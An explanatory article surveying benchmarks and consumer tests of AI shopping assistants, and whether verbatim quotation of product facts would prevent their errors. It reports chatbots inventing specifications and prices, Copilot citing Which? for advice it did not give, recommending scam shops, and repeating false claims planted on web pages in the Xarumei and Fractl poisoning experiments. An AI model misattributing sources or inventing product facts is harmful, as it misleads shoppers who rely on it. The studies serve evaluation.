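A test with assigned relevance labels gives better evidence of wrong choices. For each of 500 search queries, the models received four product titles, one an exact match and three irrelevant. Claude chose the match for 73.6% of the queries and GPT-5.4 for 70.2%, compared with 25% expected from random choice. The researchers had cut each title to 120 characters, so the models may have missed some matches because the words that identified them were gone. Some labels were also wrong, so not every miss was a model error.

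### ShoppingComp and the search for the right product

Researchers can avoid relying on forum opinion by having experts find the suitable products in advance. For *ShoppingComp*, a benchmark that ByteDance released in November 2025, Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had 35 experts help prepare 145 shopping questions covering 558 scenarios. Of the questions, 97 test product recommendations and 48 test whether the model notices a hazard. Models could search the live web. For a question about gaming mice, the researchers collected 34 candidates and confirmed that only three met every requirement.

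The main score is again F1, which here compares the recommended products with the verified list. If the list has three mice and a model recommends five, only one of which is on the list, its precision is 20%, its recall is 33% and its F1 is 25%. A model that recommends just one mouse from the list gets an F1 of only 50%, though most shoppers would be satisfied with that answer.

The table also gives the average share of requirements that the recommended products met, and the share of reasons in the reports that were factually correct and logically sound. A later revision of the paper added the scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

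| Who answered | Precision | Recall | F1 | Requirements met | Valid reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.5% | 24.6% | 30.0% | 68.2% | 91.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 21.2% | 24.4% | 22.7% | 62.4% | 87.7% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 17.7% | 30.9% | 22.5% | 59.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5% | 26.0% | 17.8% | 52.1% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5 | 12.7% | 26.9% | 17.2% | 48.7% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.3% | 16.4% | 15.8% | 57.1% | 88.0% |
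| GPT-4o | 8.1% | 12.7% | 9.9% | 35.3% | 74.3% |

GPT-5.2's F1 was low, at 17.76%, but the experts reached only 30.02%. The researchers had removed questions that most of the tested systems answered correctly, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests. The scoring also counted any suitable product missing from the verified list as wrong. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.2 already scored well above GPT-4o.

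The experts recommended fewer unsuitable products than the models did. They found about the same share of the verified products as GPT-5.2, but their precision was almost three times as high. Tou and colleagues conclude that models tend to gather many products that meet only some of the requirements.

GPT-5.2 gave valid reasons as often as the experts, but the products it recommended met far fewer of the requirements. If both scores are right, it made more serious errors in choosing products than in describing them. A report can correctly explain that a product lacks a feature and still recommend it. But a language model did the judging, and a lenient judge could produce the same gap. GPT-5's products met 48.7% of the requirements when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them and 36.6% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

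Without search tools, the models found only 1% to 3% of the verified products, as the theory of rare facts would predict for obscure items. With search, GPT-5 looked up several specific monitors and checked details on manufacturers' specification sheets, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made one broad search and relied on a single Amazon page.

On the 48 hazard questions, GPT-5.2 gave a safe response 35.4% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the experts. One hazard is using a metal container in an appliance's microwave mode. A system could quote the manual's warning, but it would first have to recognize from the shopper's plans that the warning applied.

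### Scoring advice against experts' criteria

Experts can specify what a good reply should do instead of which products are right. Amazon researchers released *Shopping Reasoning Bench* (Fan, Min and colleagues, 2026) in June 2026. It contains 525 shopping tasks and 10,863 yes-or-no criteria collected from retail experts. More than half of the tasks involve several turns of conversation. The criteria cover matters such as compatibility, trade-offs and changes in the shopper's preferences.

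Amazon gives each required criterion a weight of 5 and each optional one a weight of 1. Suppose a reply is graded on three required criteria and two optional ones, for a total weight of 17. If it fails one required criterion, it scores 12/17, or 71%. If it fails both optional ones instead, it scores 15/17, or 88%.

Nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families scored between 57% and 77% overall. In multi-turn conversations, they scored 13 to 29 percentage points lower on optional criteria than on required ones. Their scores also fell by 4 to 18 points as the conversations progressed. A chatbot may therefore give adequate advice at first but worse advice when the shopper mentions a new need or changes the budget.

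*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) isolates the advice by giving every model the same product information and no web access. It has 169 cases based on real commercial shopping needs, and 1,328 criteria. In one case, the deadline for a gift has passed, everything must fit in one bag, and the hospital's list and the feeding plan are unknown. A good reply should leave both open instead of guessing.

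"Core" criteria cover required behaviour, including support for product claims. "Excellence" criteria reward further help with the decision, such as useful comparisons, clear priorities and conditional advice. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Model | Core | Excellence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.0% | 36.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.3% | 37.2% |
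| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 39.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 88.8% | 26.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 87.0% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 71.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 68.9% | 21.1% |

The best models of late 2026 met nearly all the basic requirements (Core) when given the product information, but none met even 40% of the criteria for excellent advice (Excellence). GPT-6.1 Sol ranked first on Core but only sixth on Excellence, so handling the facts carefully did not guarantee a helpful answer.

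DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked the replies first, including its own, and one human expert then reviewed the marks. In the first run, the expert agreed with 99.69% of them. That is reassuring, although the expert might have agreed less often if they had marked the replies without seeing the model's marks.

### Which failures quotation would prevent

Two of the teams sorted failures by type, which allows a rough estimate of how much quoting product facts verbatim could help. In *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, first released in March 2026), agents had to search almost 1.3 million products from the shopping site Lazada and find the user's preferences in a long record of earlier conversations. Half of the tasks asked for one product, and the other half for several that qualified for a voucher and fitted a budget.

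GPT-5 succeeded in 75% of the tasks for one product and 54% of those for several, or 64.5% overall. A language model then classified 69 of GPT-5's failures from 200 tasks.

| Failure | Number | Would quotation prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating an attribute without checking it | 27 | Yes, it would prevent the statement |
| Combining products from different shops despite the voucher's terms | 11 | No, though software could compare the shops |
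| Recommending several products when the user wants one | 9 | No |
| Inventing or misattributing a specification or price | 8 | Yes, if each quotation has the right product's name |
| Claiming a preference without checking the conversation | 7 | Only if the system must also quote the user |
| Skipping necessary searches | 7 | No |

In the largest group, GPT-5 described products as "ultrasonic" or "pet-safe", for example, without confirming this on the product's page. It had usually inferred the attribute from the product's title. Such inferences also cause unsupported claims in ordinary RAG answers.

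Quoting product facts could have prevented the false or unchecked statements in at most 35 of the 69 failures (27 + 8), or 51%. If the agent had then found a suitable product each time, its successes would have risen from 131 to 166 of the 200 tasks, or 83%. If it had abstained each time, its successes would have stayed at 131, but 35 users would have avoided a misleading recommendation.

Much of the benefit would come from making the agent open the product page, because an agent that checked the page and then described the product in its own words could avoid most of the same errors. In the same study, a small model trained with extra rewards for useful searches and page views succeeded in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.5% without those rewards. With 200 test tasks, this difference could be due to chance. Better knowledge of the user helped GPT-5, whose success rate rose from 64.5% to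 79.0% when it received the relevant past conversations directly.

Failures in *CARTBench* have a similar mix of causes. Unsupported claims about products made up 30.8% of the failures on Core criteria, and unsupported claims about the sale another 5.5%. Quotation could prevent both kinds, or 36.3% of the total. In a further 10.0%, the evidence did not match the product. Quotation would prevent this error only if software kept each quotation attached to the right product.

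If this mix applies to every model and preventing an unsupported claim turns a failure into a pass, quoting product facts would raise Qwen3.5 35B's Core score from 68.9% to about 80%, but GPT-6.1 Sol's only from 95.9% to about 97%. The best models already make few of the errors that quoting prevents, at least when they have the right product information.

Another 22.1% of the Core failures were unjustified claims that a product suited the user. For example, a data sheet might list soft ear pads for a pair of headphones, and the model's answer might claim that they will be comfortable with glasses. A quote-only answer would omit that claim, but recommending the headphones would still imply that they suit the shopper.

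Quoting product facts would also do little to prevent most of the remaining failures, such as missing an essential check, violating a requirement or treating an unknown preference as known. Dai and colleagues found that 13.0% of replies that passed all the assessed checks on the user's needs and the product evidence still failed to justify a workable plan. For example, a chatbot might quote every item's size correctly but recommend more than will fit in the bag.

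## Tests of the chatbots that shoppers use

Most benchmarks test a model under conditions that researchers control. The answers a shopper gets also depend on what the chatbot's search finds that day, how old the prices in its product feed are, and sometimes whether the shopper pays for a subscription. Consumer groups, companies, journalists and academics have tested the finished services by typing in questions as a shopper would. They usually can't see which model produced an answer or all the information it used, so they can find errors more easily than they can explain them.

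### What "wrong 86% of the time" means

In September 2026, Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, published a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that the company asked the free and paid versions of each service 220 questions about products such as laptops, televisions, mattresses, sunscreen and robot vacuums. Product.ai asked each version every question five times and collected 8,794 responses.

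The best-known result is that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict. A conflict is a contradiction about a checkable detail, such as a price, a specification or whether a product is still current. Product.ai counted questions, each of which had about 40 answers, but Cawley (2026), in *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time*, treats the figure as the share of wrong answers. If one version of one service kept giving a different battery life from the other seven, the whole question could presumably count toward the 86%.

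The share of questions that produce a conflict can be much higher than the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose each of the eight versions consistently gets the battery life wrong for 15% of headphones, and the errors are independent. The probability that all eight give the right figure is 0.85⁸, or 0.27, so about 73% of the questions would produce a conflict even though 85% of the answers were right. An error rate of 22% would be enough to produce conflicts on 86% of questions. Real answers contain several details each, so the error rate per detail could be even lower.

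The error rate could also be higher than 86%. If all eight versions repeated the same outdated specification, they would agree and the question would show no conflict.

Questions that compared two products produced conflicts 97% of the time, while simple factual questions did so 75% of the time. Most of the gap could be due to comparisons involving two products, rather than chatbots being bad at comparing. If each product independently had a 75% chance of producing a conflict, the chance of at least one conflict would be 94% (1 − 0.25²).

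The evidence on prices is clearer because Product.ai compared the chatbots' answers with current listings. Of the 913 price answers it could check, 85% matched the listed price. The other 15% were off by a median of $300. Cawley quotes the researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong", and adds that one wrong price in ten was off by as much as $500.

Errors of that size seem more likely to come from giving the price of a different product, such as the same laptop with more memory or a larger mattress, than from miscopying digits. An expired sale could have a similar effect. If those are the main causes, quoting prices verbatim would have prevented few of the errors, and showing the exact configuration and the date beside the price would help more.

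Product.ai also measured how often each service made a costly error. Among the paid versions, the rates were 14% for Perplexity, 17% for ChatGPT, 21% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. The free version of Claude had a rate of 44%, about twice that of the paid version, while Gemini's free version was close to its paid one at 56%. Gemini's free version also contradicted itself most often, in 29% of cases.

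Neither news report explains what made an error costly. Most of these rates are higher than the 15% of checked prices that were wrong, so costly errors must include more than wrong prices, or the rates must count something other than single answers. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing the services than for estimating a shopper's risk.

Product.ai also has a commercial interest in the result because its business is checking product claims. Dakota Nunley, its head of search product, advised shoppers to explore with AI but confirm the details with other services or on manufacturers' websites. A Perplexity spokesperson dismissed the criticism and said the company focuses on accuracy, according to The News International. The companies behind the other three services did not respond.

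### Prices missing from the seller's page

A chatbot can also state a price when the seller has published none. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes a study by BeSeenByAI, a company that helps websites get cited by AI systems. BeSeenByAI examined 1,101 pricing pages and found that 32.8% showed no price to an automated reader. In about four in ten of those cases, the seller had left the price out on purpose, for example because it depended on a sales call. The other cases were accidental. Some pages showed the price to human visitors but loaded it with a script that a basic page reader never runs.

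The researchers then took 136 websites on which they had found no price anywhere and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search switched on, how much each brand cost. 78.5% of the responses still included a price, compared with 96.7% for 50 pages that did show one.

The chatbots could have found that 78.5% of the prices on other websites rather than inventing them. About a third of the answers did not cite the brand's own site. Review and comparison sites, such as G2 and Capterra, made up roughly a quarter of the outside citations.

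The assistants gave different prices for 39.2% of the websites where the researchers could compare answers. The researchers checked all 38 cases by hand.

| What they found | Cases | Effect of quoting the price exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number for the right company | 10 | Prevents an invented price but not an outdated one |
| A different business with the same name | 6 | None, though a label could reveal the mistake |
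| Different plans or billing periods | 17 | Helps if the quotation includes the plan and period |
| Practically identical prices | 4 | None needed |
| An error in the researchers' own data | 1 | None needed |

If 38 cases are 39.2% of the comparable websites, there were about 97 comparable websites. The 16 cases with a wrong number or the wrong business are then about 16% of these websites, much less than 39.2%. The largest group of cases came from answers about different plans, and each of those prices may have been correct for its plan.

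The article's headline refers to stores, but plans, billing periods and prices per seat are typical of software subscriptions. The results may not apply to headphones, which have many retailers and a price on nearly every page. BeSeenByAI ran the test only once, and it sells services to companies that want AI systems to read their websites correctly. Its co-founder Ben Pines told the newspaper that brands should fix the problem themselves.

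A system that could only quote sellers' own pages would have had to abstain for all 136 websites. If it could also quote review sites, it might show an old price, but the shopper would see that the price came from a reviewer. A product feed would solve the problem of unreadable pages more directly.

AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) comes close to applying the substring check to a live chatbot. On 1 December 2026, the company, which reviews and lists business software, used a program to compare every amount in 20 ChatGPT answers with the vendor's pricing page, captured that morning. Three answers had no usable page to compare with. Of the other 17, eight contained only amounts on the page, eight contained at least one amount that was not on it, and one matched only in another currency.

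Capturing the page on the same morning removes most of the uncertainty about price changes. But an amount that isn't on the page can still be correct. If the page lists $120 a year, an answer of $10 a month is correct but fails the check. The company therefore treats such amounts as needing verification, not as errors. With only 17 answers, the true rate of missing amounts could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 72%.

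Claims about stock have received less attention. Landymore's *ChatGPT Is Already Bungling Product Recommendations* describes a trial by The Verge in 2025, before the Nintendo Switch 2 games console went on sale. ChatGPT named Nintendo's own online store among the retailers with "rapid sellouts", although that store had not started selling the console. Other retailers had probably sold out, and the model seems to have extended the claim to Nintendo's store. A system that had to quote the stock status from the store's own page could not have made this error. This was a single question about an unreleased product, so it can't show how often such errors occur.

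### When a chatbot misreports its source

Testers can check a chatbot's report of published advice more easily than its report of a price, which is more likely to have changed since the chatbot read it. Which?, a British consumer organisation that tests products and advises shoppers, tested six AI tools in September 2025. In reply to a travel question, Microsoft's Copilot listed Which? as a source but based its answer on other research instead of the organisation's advice.

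Quoting Which?'s existing advice would have been enough here. Software could have copied the relevant passage and named Which? as the source, and done the same for any research that disagreed. Instead, Copilot's list of sources gave readers reason to think that Which? agreed with its answer. Similarly, a chatbot could recommend one pair of headphones while linking to a magazine that preferred another.

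Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes in more detail a subtler error, which arose when testers asked what rights customers have if their broadband is slower than promised. The British regulator Ofcom has a voluntary code that lets customers leave their contracts without a penalty if the provider fails to deliver the promised speed. This right applies only if the provider has signed the code.

ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI all missed that some providers have not signed the code. AI Overviews and Meta AI also claimed that customers could leave any contract without a penalty. The code allows this only for some customers. Both answers left out that condition, so a customer who acted on them could face an exit charge.

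A full quotation from the code would probably have included the condition, because a rule about signatories has to mention them. Customers would still have to find out whether their provider had signed it, and a good generated answer could tell them to check that first.

The testers also planted mistakes in some questions. In one, they asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, although the limit for these tax-free British savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

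Quotation alone would not catch a false premise in a question. A system looking for text about investing an ISA could return several accurate passages that omit the £20,000 limit. To select a passage that gives the limit, it would have to detect that the number in the question needed checking.

### The Which? scores

Experts from Which?, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked 228 responses for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility included giving clear warnings, such as to consult a doctor. The experts combined the marks into one score per tool.

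| Tool | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% |
| Gemini | 69% |
| Copilot | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 64% |
| Meta AI | 55% |

An accurate answer could lose marks for being unclear or lacking a warning, and an answer with one serious error could still earn marks for relevance, so ChatGPT's 64% does not mean that 36% of its answers were false. The four highest scores are within three points of one another, too close to rank the tools reliably on 40 questions. AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the questions, so its score covers a different set.

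The questions were about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights, and none of the published examples was about which product to buy. The results are therefore most relevant to questions about policies, where an answer depends on conditions and exceptions. They also apply to the tools as they were in September 2025. OpenAI replied at the time that GPT-5 was its most accurate model, and it has since released newer ones.

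Which? also criticised some of the sources the chatbots used. AI Overviews used a three-year-old Reddit thread to answer a question about when to book flights. When asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the government's free service and companies that charge high fees.

The organisation commissioned an online survey of 4,189 British adults in the same month. About half (51%) said they used AI to search the web, and 47% of those users trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. About a third of all respondents (34%) believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. These answers were self-reported, and the survey did not test whether respondents would notice a wrong answer.

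Most of the companies that replied emphasised that users should check the answers. Google said the Gemini app reminds users to double-check information and refers them to professionals on sensitive topics. Microsoft pointed to Copilot's linked citations and encouraged people to verify what they read. OpenAI recommended ChatGPT's search tool for researching products because it shows where information comes from. Meta did not comment, and Laughlin received only an automated acknowledgement from Perplexity.

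### Recommendations compared with laboratory tests

In October 2024, the Australian consumer group CHOICE asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Meta AI to suggest five good products in each of several household categories, then compared the suggestions with its own laboratory results. CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* presents five of the most dubious suggestions.

| Product | Chatbot | Result in CHOICE's tests |
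|---|---|---|
| Samsung Jet Bot AI+ robot vacuum | ChatGPT | 25% for pet hair, 33% for carpet cleaning |
| Ninja AF160 air fryer | ChatGPT | 60% for frozen chips, third worst of 37 models |
| Arlo Essential video doorbell | ChatGPT | 40% for sound quality, among the worst five of 18 |
| Stokke Sleepi Mini V3 bassinet | Meta AI | Failed an in-house safety test |
| Kmart Anko 3-in-1 portable cot | Meta AI | Serious safety failure |

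The robot vacuum shows how a recommendation can fail without containing an obviously false product fact. ChatGPT highly recommended the vacuum, which has a list price of 1,699 Australian dollars, and described its suction as strong. That may well be true, and a quote-only system could probably copy a similar phrase from the manufacturer's page. But strong suction doesn't guarantee that a vacuum picks up pet hair, and this one came equal second-worst in CHOICE's test.

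For this product, the source matters far more than whether the chatbot quotes it or generates an answer. A quotation from the laboratory test would have warned the shopper, but one from the manufacturer would have encouraged the purchase. When CHOICE asked the chatbots about their sources, ChatGPT listed manufacturers, social media, forums and some commercial comparison sites. Meta AI indicated that it relied only on retailers' websites for bassinets and cots. These replies are also generated text, so they are weak evidence of what the systems used.

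The two baby products are more serious cases, though laboratories disagreed about them. CHOICE found that the mattresses were not firm enough and could pose a suffocation risk. Stokke had an accredited laboratory retest its mattress, and the sample passed. Kmart produced reports from other laboratories showing that its products met safety standards. CHOICE stood by its results. It used its own test for bassinets because Australia had no standard for them at the time, and it tested cots against a voluntary standard stricter than the mandatory one.

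A chatbot that quoted only one verdict on the bassinet would hide this dispute from parents. It would inform them better by showing the failed test, the passed retest and the name of each laboratory. Exact quotations are well suited to this, but the chatbot's search has to find both results first.

CHOICE picked its five examples because they were bad. It does not give the total number of recommendations or how many of the recommended products did well in its tests, so no one can calculate an error rate. It acknowledges that the chatbots occasionally suggested good products. The free chatbots of October 2024 are also long out of date. CHOICE publishes product reviews, so it competes with chatbots for the same readers. OpenAI did not respond to CHOICE's questions, and Meta only pointed to its disclaimer.

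In a similar test by Which?, described in *AI told us to buy these 8 products*, Morgan asked a virtual assistant for the "best" products. Its recommendations included an unsafe child car seat and a mobile phone that no longer received support. The specifications on a phone's data sheet can all remain accurate after the manufacturer stops supporting it, so a system that quoted only the data sheet would not tell the shopper that support had ended.

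Consumer Reports, another consumer organisation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the most reliable three-row SUV and compared their answers with those of AskCR, its own AI adviser for paying members. It concluded that the general chatbots can help car buyers but cannot replace critical thinking. The comparison is more a demonstration than a test because it used one question about one kind of car, and Consumer Reports benefits if AskCR looks better.

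### OpenAI's own accuracy figures

Consumer groups publish selected examples, which do not show how often a recommended product fails to fit the request. OpenAI measured this for the shopping research feature it launched in November 2025. The feature reached 52% product accuracy, compared with 37% for ordinary ChatGPT Search, according to Search Engine Journal. At 52%, about five products in a list of ten would meet all the user's stated requirements.

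OpenAI built the test from difficult queries with many constraints, which helps to explain the low numbers. If each query had five requirements and a product met each one independently, an 88% chance of meeting each requirement would give a 53% chance of meeting all five (0.88⁵), and an 82% chance would give 37%. On those assumptions, shopping research would get any single requirement wrong only about one time in eight.

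The percentage does not distinguish between minor and serious failures. A fridge that is not in the shopper's preferred colour may still suit them, but one that exceeds their maximum width is useless.

It also doesn't distinguish between misreading a specification and ignoring one. If the model wrote that a 70 cm wide fridge was 60 cm wide, quoting the data sheet would have corrected the error. If the model had the right width and recommended the fridge anyway, a quotation would at least have let the shopper see that it wouldn't fit.

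OpenAI designed this test and ran it on its own product, which used a small version of GPT-5 that is now old. OpenAI's launch warning about prices and stock also covered product features, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

### Asking the same question again

A shopper who asks a chatbot the same question twice may get different answers, yet accuracy tests often take one answer as representative of a service. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured this variation. They extracted 2,528 requests for commercial advice from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. They then chose 117 short, general questions about physical products and sent each one three times to each of five services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google Search, and the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that software developers use. Of 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response.

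To compare two answers, they calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of products that both answers recommend divided by the number of different products in the two answers together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a chatbot first recommends the HX-4410, the HX-4400 and a third pair of headphones. When asked again, it recommends the HX-4410 and two pairs that were not on the first list. The two lists name five different products and share one, so their overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. Overlap ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

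The third column of the table converts each average into the equivalent for two lists of five products. The last two columns give shares of the answers that recommended a product or brand.

| Service | Average overlap between repeats | Shared products, if each list has five | States a first-person preference | Calls a product "best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.178 | About 1.5 | 79% | 73% |
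| Gemini | 0.287 | About 2.2 | 7% | 43% |
| AI Overviews | 0.421 | About 3 | 2% | 48% |

ChatGPT was the least consistent of the three. Its answers to the same question overlapped with one another about as little as they did with those from AI Overviews. It was also the most likely to present a product as its own pick. When asked which phone has the best camera, for example, it introduced its choice with "my pick right now is". A shopper could easily read this as a settled judgement, although asking again might have produced a different phone.

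The true overlaps are somewhat higher than the measured ones because the researchers did not merge different names for one product. They counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as two phones, for example. The effect can be large for short lists. If two lists of three products share two but name one of them differently, the measured overlap drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

A chatbot's recommendations can change without being wrong. The questions had a median length of eight words, and the researchers excluded very specific ones. Dozens of headphones might reasonably answer a question this general, and a different selection each time could be useful. The researchers did not check whether the recommended products were good or whether the product facts were true.

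Some of the variation comes from web search. Amplifying's *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* reports an average overlap of 0.278 in its own test of ChatGPT, with 0.144 for answers based on web search and 0.312 for those based on training data. The questions that trigger a search may differ from the others, so search might not explain the whole gap.

But recommendations also vary when search plays no part. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models chose from the same 20 products 1,980 times and never agreed on the top product. Since the options were the same, the disagreement must have come from how the models weighed them. Exact quotations would have described the products more reliably, but they would not have made the models prefer the same one.

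In the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the sources differed between services even more than the products did. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of 5.4% of the websites they displayed, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had none in common. ChatGPT most often displayed the review sites TechRadar and Tom's Guide. AI Overviews relied more on forums and video, with Reddit in 35% of the answers that showed sources and YouTube in 30%. Two services could therefore quote their sources accurately and still give a shopper different verdicts.

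Repeating a question also brought up new sources. ChatGPT displayed an average of 2.65 websites per question after one request and 5.56 after three. In the developer version of ChatGPT, the search returned about 37 pages per request, but the answer cited only about three of them.

In the median Gemini answer, 39% of the characters were in text with a linked source. The rest could include greetings, questions and advice that needs no source, so it was not necessarily unsupported. The researchers did not check whether the linked pages supported the text.

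The developer versions did not reproduce what shoppers see. When the researchers sent a question to ChatGPT's website and then immediately to its developer version, the two answers shared 12.0% of their websites on average. For Gemini, the figure was 14.8%. Benchmarks that test a developer version may therefore poorly represent the chatbot with the same name. The researchers could not confirm that ChatGPT's website and developer version used the same model, so some of the difference may be due to different models.

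The audit used logged-out sessions on connections in the Netherlands, and most of the questions were in English. A logged-in shopper with past conversations might get steadier recommendations, or just different ones. AI Overviews appeared and could be analysed in only 134 of 351 searches, so its higher consistency applies only to questions that Google answered with an overview.

### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

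Outside testers may soon be able to see more of how ChatGPT works. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online safety. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million (PPC Land, 2026). The designation brings tougher obligations, such as removing illegal content, and possible fines (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026).

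The duties most relevant to shopping advice concern systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection in online purchases. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that ChatGPT must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. That access could help answer questions their own audit could not, such as which model wrote an answer and whether a recommendation depended on a page the shopper never saw. The designation does not itself require every price or specification in an answer to be correct.

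PPC Land gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026, while the law firm Slaughter and May gives it as January 2027. All the tests described here therefore took place before the new obligations applied.

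## Tests with false sellers, false brands and false claims

An exact quotation from a false page is still a false answer. A manufacturer's data sheet is unlikely to be false, so the earlier four-factor example used a 97% chance that the source was true. The risk is much larger for an unfamiliar shop or brand. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for fake shops in chatbots' answers, planted companies they had invented, and questioned retailers' assistants about doubtful claims in real listings.

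### Fake shops in live answers

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, ranging from large ones such as Lululemon and Birkenstock to much smaller ones. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, gives sample questions, such as which websites are best for buying a brand and whether the brand ships internationally. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds.

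Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi's definition covered shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses, which may be harmless today but which a fraudster can take over to open a fake shop. Podqi also counted answers that named a risky site only to warn against it.

Only 9% of the answers that showed a risky site warned the shopper away, while 57% recommended it as a place to shop and 34% included it without comment. About 9% of all answers showed such a site, so roughly one answer in 20 recommended one. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site. If each service gave a third of these answers, the warning rates of Perplexity and Gemini would add up to only about 3%.

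Questions about international shipping and regional websites led to risky sites in 16% of answers. Sometimes the chatbots made up a regional shop for a brand that had none. A quote-only system could not invent an address, so it would have to abstain. But Perplexity also called an unrelated website the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Perplexity may have composed that guarantee or taken it from the shop's page, since a fake shop has reason to promise authenticity. If the promise was on the page, a quote-only system could have quoted it.

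The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds. Both rounds took place in the same month, so the drop could be a real improvement or just a change in search results. Podqi used prepared questions, so its figures don't show how many shoppers clicked on links to these sites or lost money. Podqi also sells protection against such sites.

Netcraft, a security company, counted only sites that attackers controlled and found a much lower rate. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that 1.7% of 2,905 AI answers contained malicious links, and that 0.28% of all the links were malicious. The questions were about matters such as logging in to a brand's online account. Perplexity again had the worst result. Netcraft's rate is probably closer to the risk of reaching a site that steals card details, while Podqi's also includes knock-offs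 and dead addresses.

### A paperweight company that did not exist

Ahrefs sells marketing software, including a tool that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025), who works at Ahrefs, describes inventing a luxury paperweight brand called Xarumei, building it a website and asking eight AI products 56 questions about it. Most of the questions contained a false premise, such as that a celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

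In the first round, nothing about Xarumei existed online except its own website, so any detail a model gave that wasn't on the site was invented. When asked why everyone on X was praising the paperweights, Copilot described a "cult favorite" prized for its craftsmanship and scarcity, although X had no such posts. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. The two ChatGPT models each answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly.

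Makosiewicz then planted three false accounts that contradicted one another. A blog post described 23 artisans in the fictional Nova City, California. On Reddit, a supposed insider described 11 in Seattle. An article on Medium, a site where anyone can publish, debunked some of the other accounts' claims but added false ones of its own, including a warehouse in Portland and a founder called Jennifer Lawson. Makosiewicz also added a page of official answers to Xarumei's website, denying several rumours and declining to give details such as sales figures.

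Gemini questioned whether the brand existed in the first round, but later described the Portland workshop as fact. Models such as Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers. The two ChatGPT models did so in under 7% of their answers and cited the official page in 84%.

Requiring verbatim quotes would have removed the admirers Copilot invented, because no page mentioned them, and the 230% rise in Black Friday sales that one model reported without a source. But a quote-only system could still have copied the claims about the Portland warehouse and its founder from the Medium article, with a working link, and passed even the strictest check that the quoted text appears in the source.

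In Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*, Roger Montti argues that the experiment did not test whether AI prefers lies to truth. An invented brand has no history, reviews or links from other sites, so nothing marked its website as more official than the other three pages. Montti counts 49 of the 56 questions as leading. The planted pages also gave the names and numbers that the questions asked for, which the official page did not disclose. He thinks the test showed that AI systems favour pages that answer the question.

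Much of this is fair, and the 37% to 39% range does not estimate the error rate for a brand such as Levi's. Still, a shopper who finds an unknown shop online has about as much information as the models had. The planted claims were also false regardless of the official page's status.

Montti's point about withheld details also applies to quotation. If someone asks how many paperweights Xarumei sells, a program that searches for answers will probably quote the planted "634 units in 2023" rather than the company's "We don't publish unit counts or revenue".

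### A fake company among five real ones

The marketing agency Fractl isolated the repetition of planted text more cleanly in *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026). Researchers gave nine models sets of six search results and asked for recommendations. Five results were about real companies. In half of the main tests, the sixth was about a company the researchers had just made up, such as Vantreno or Korvath. They wrote the search results themselves and varied the order, the strength of the praise and the instructions.

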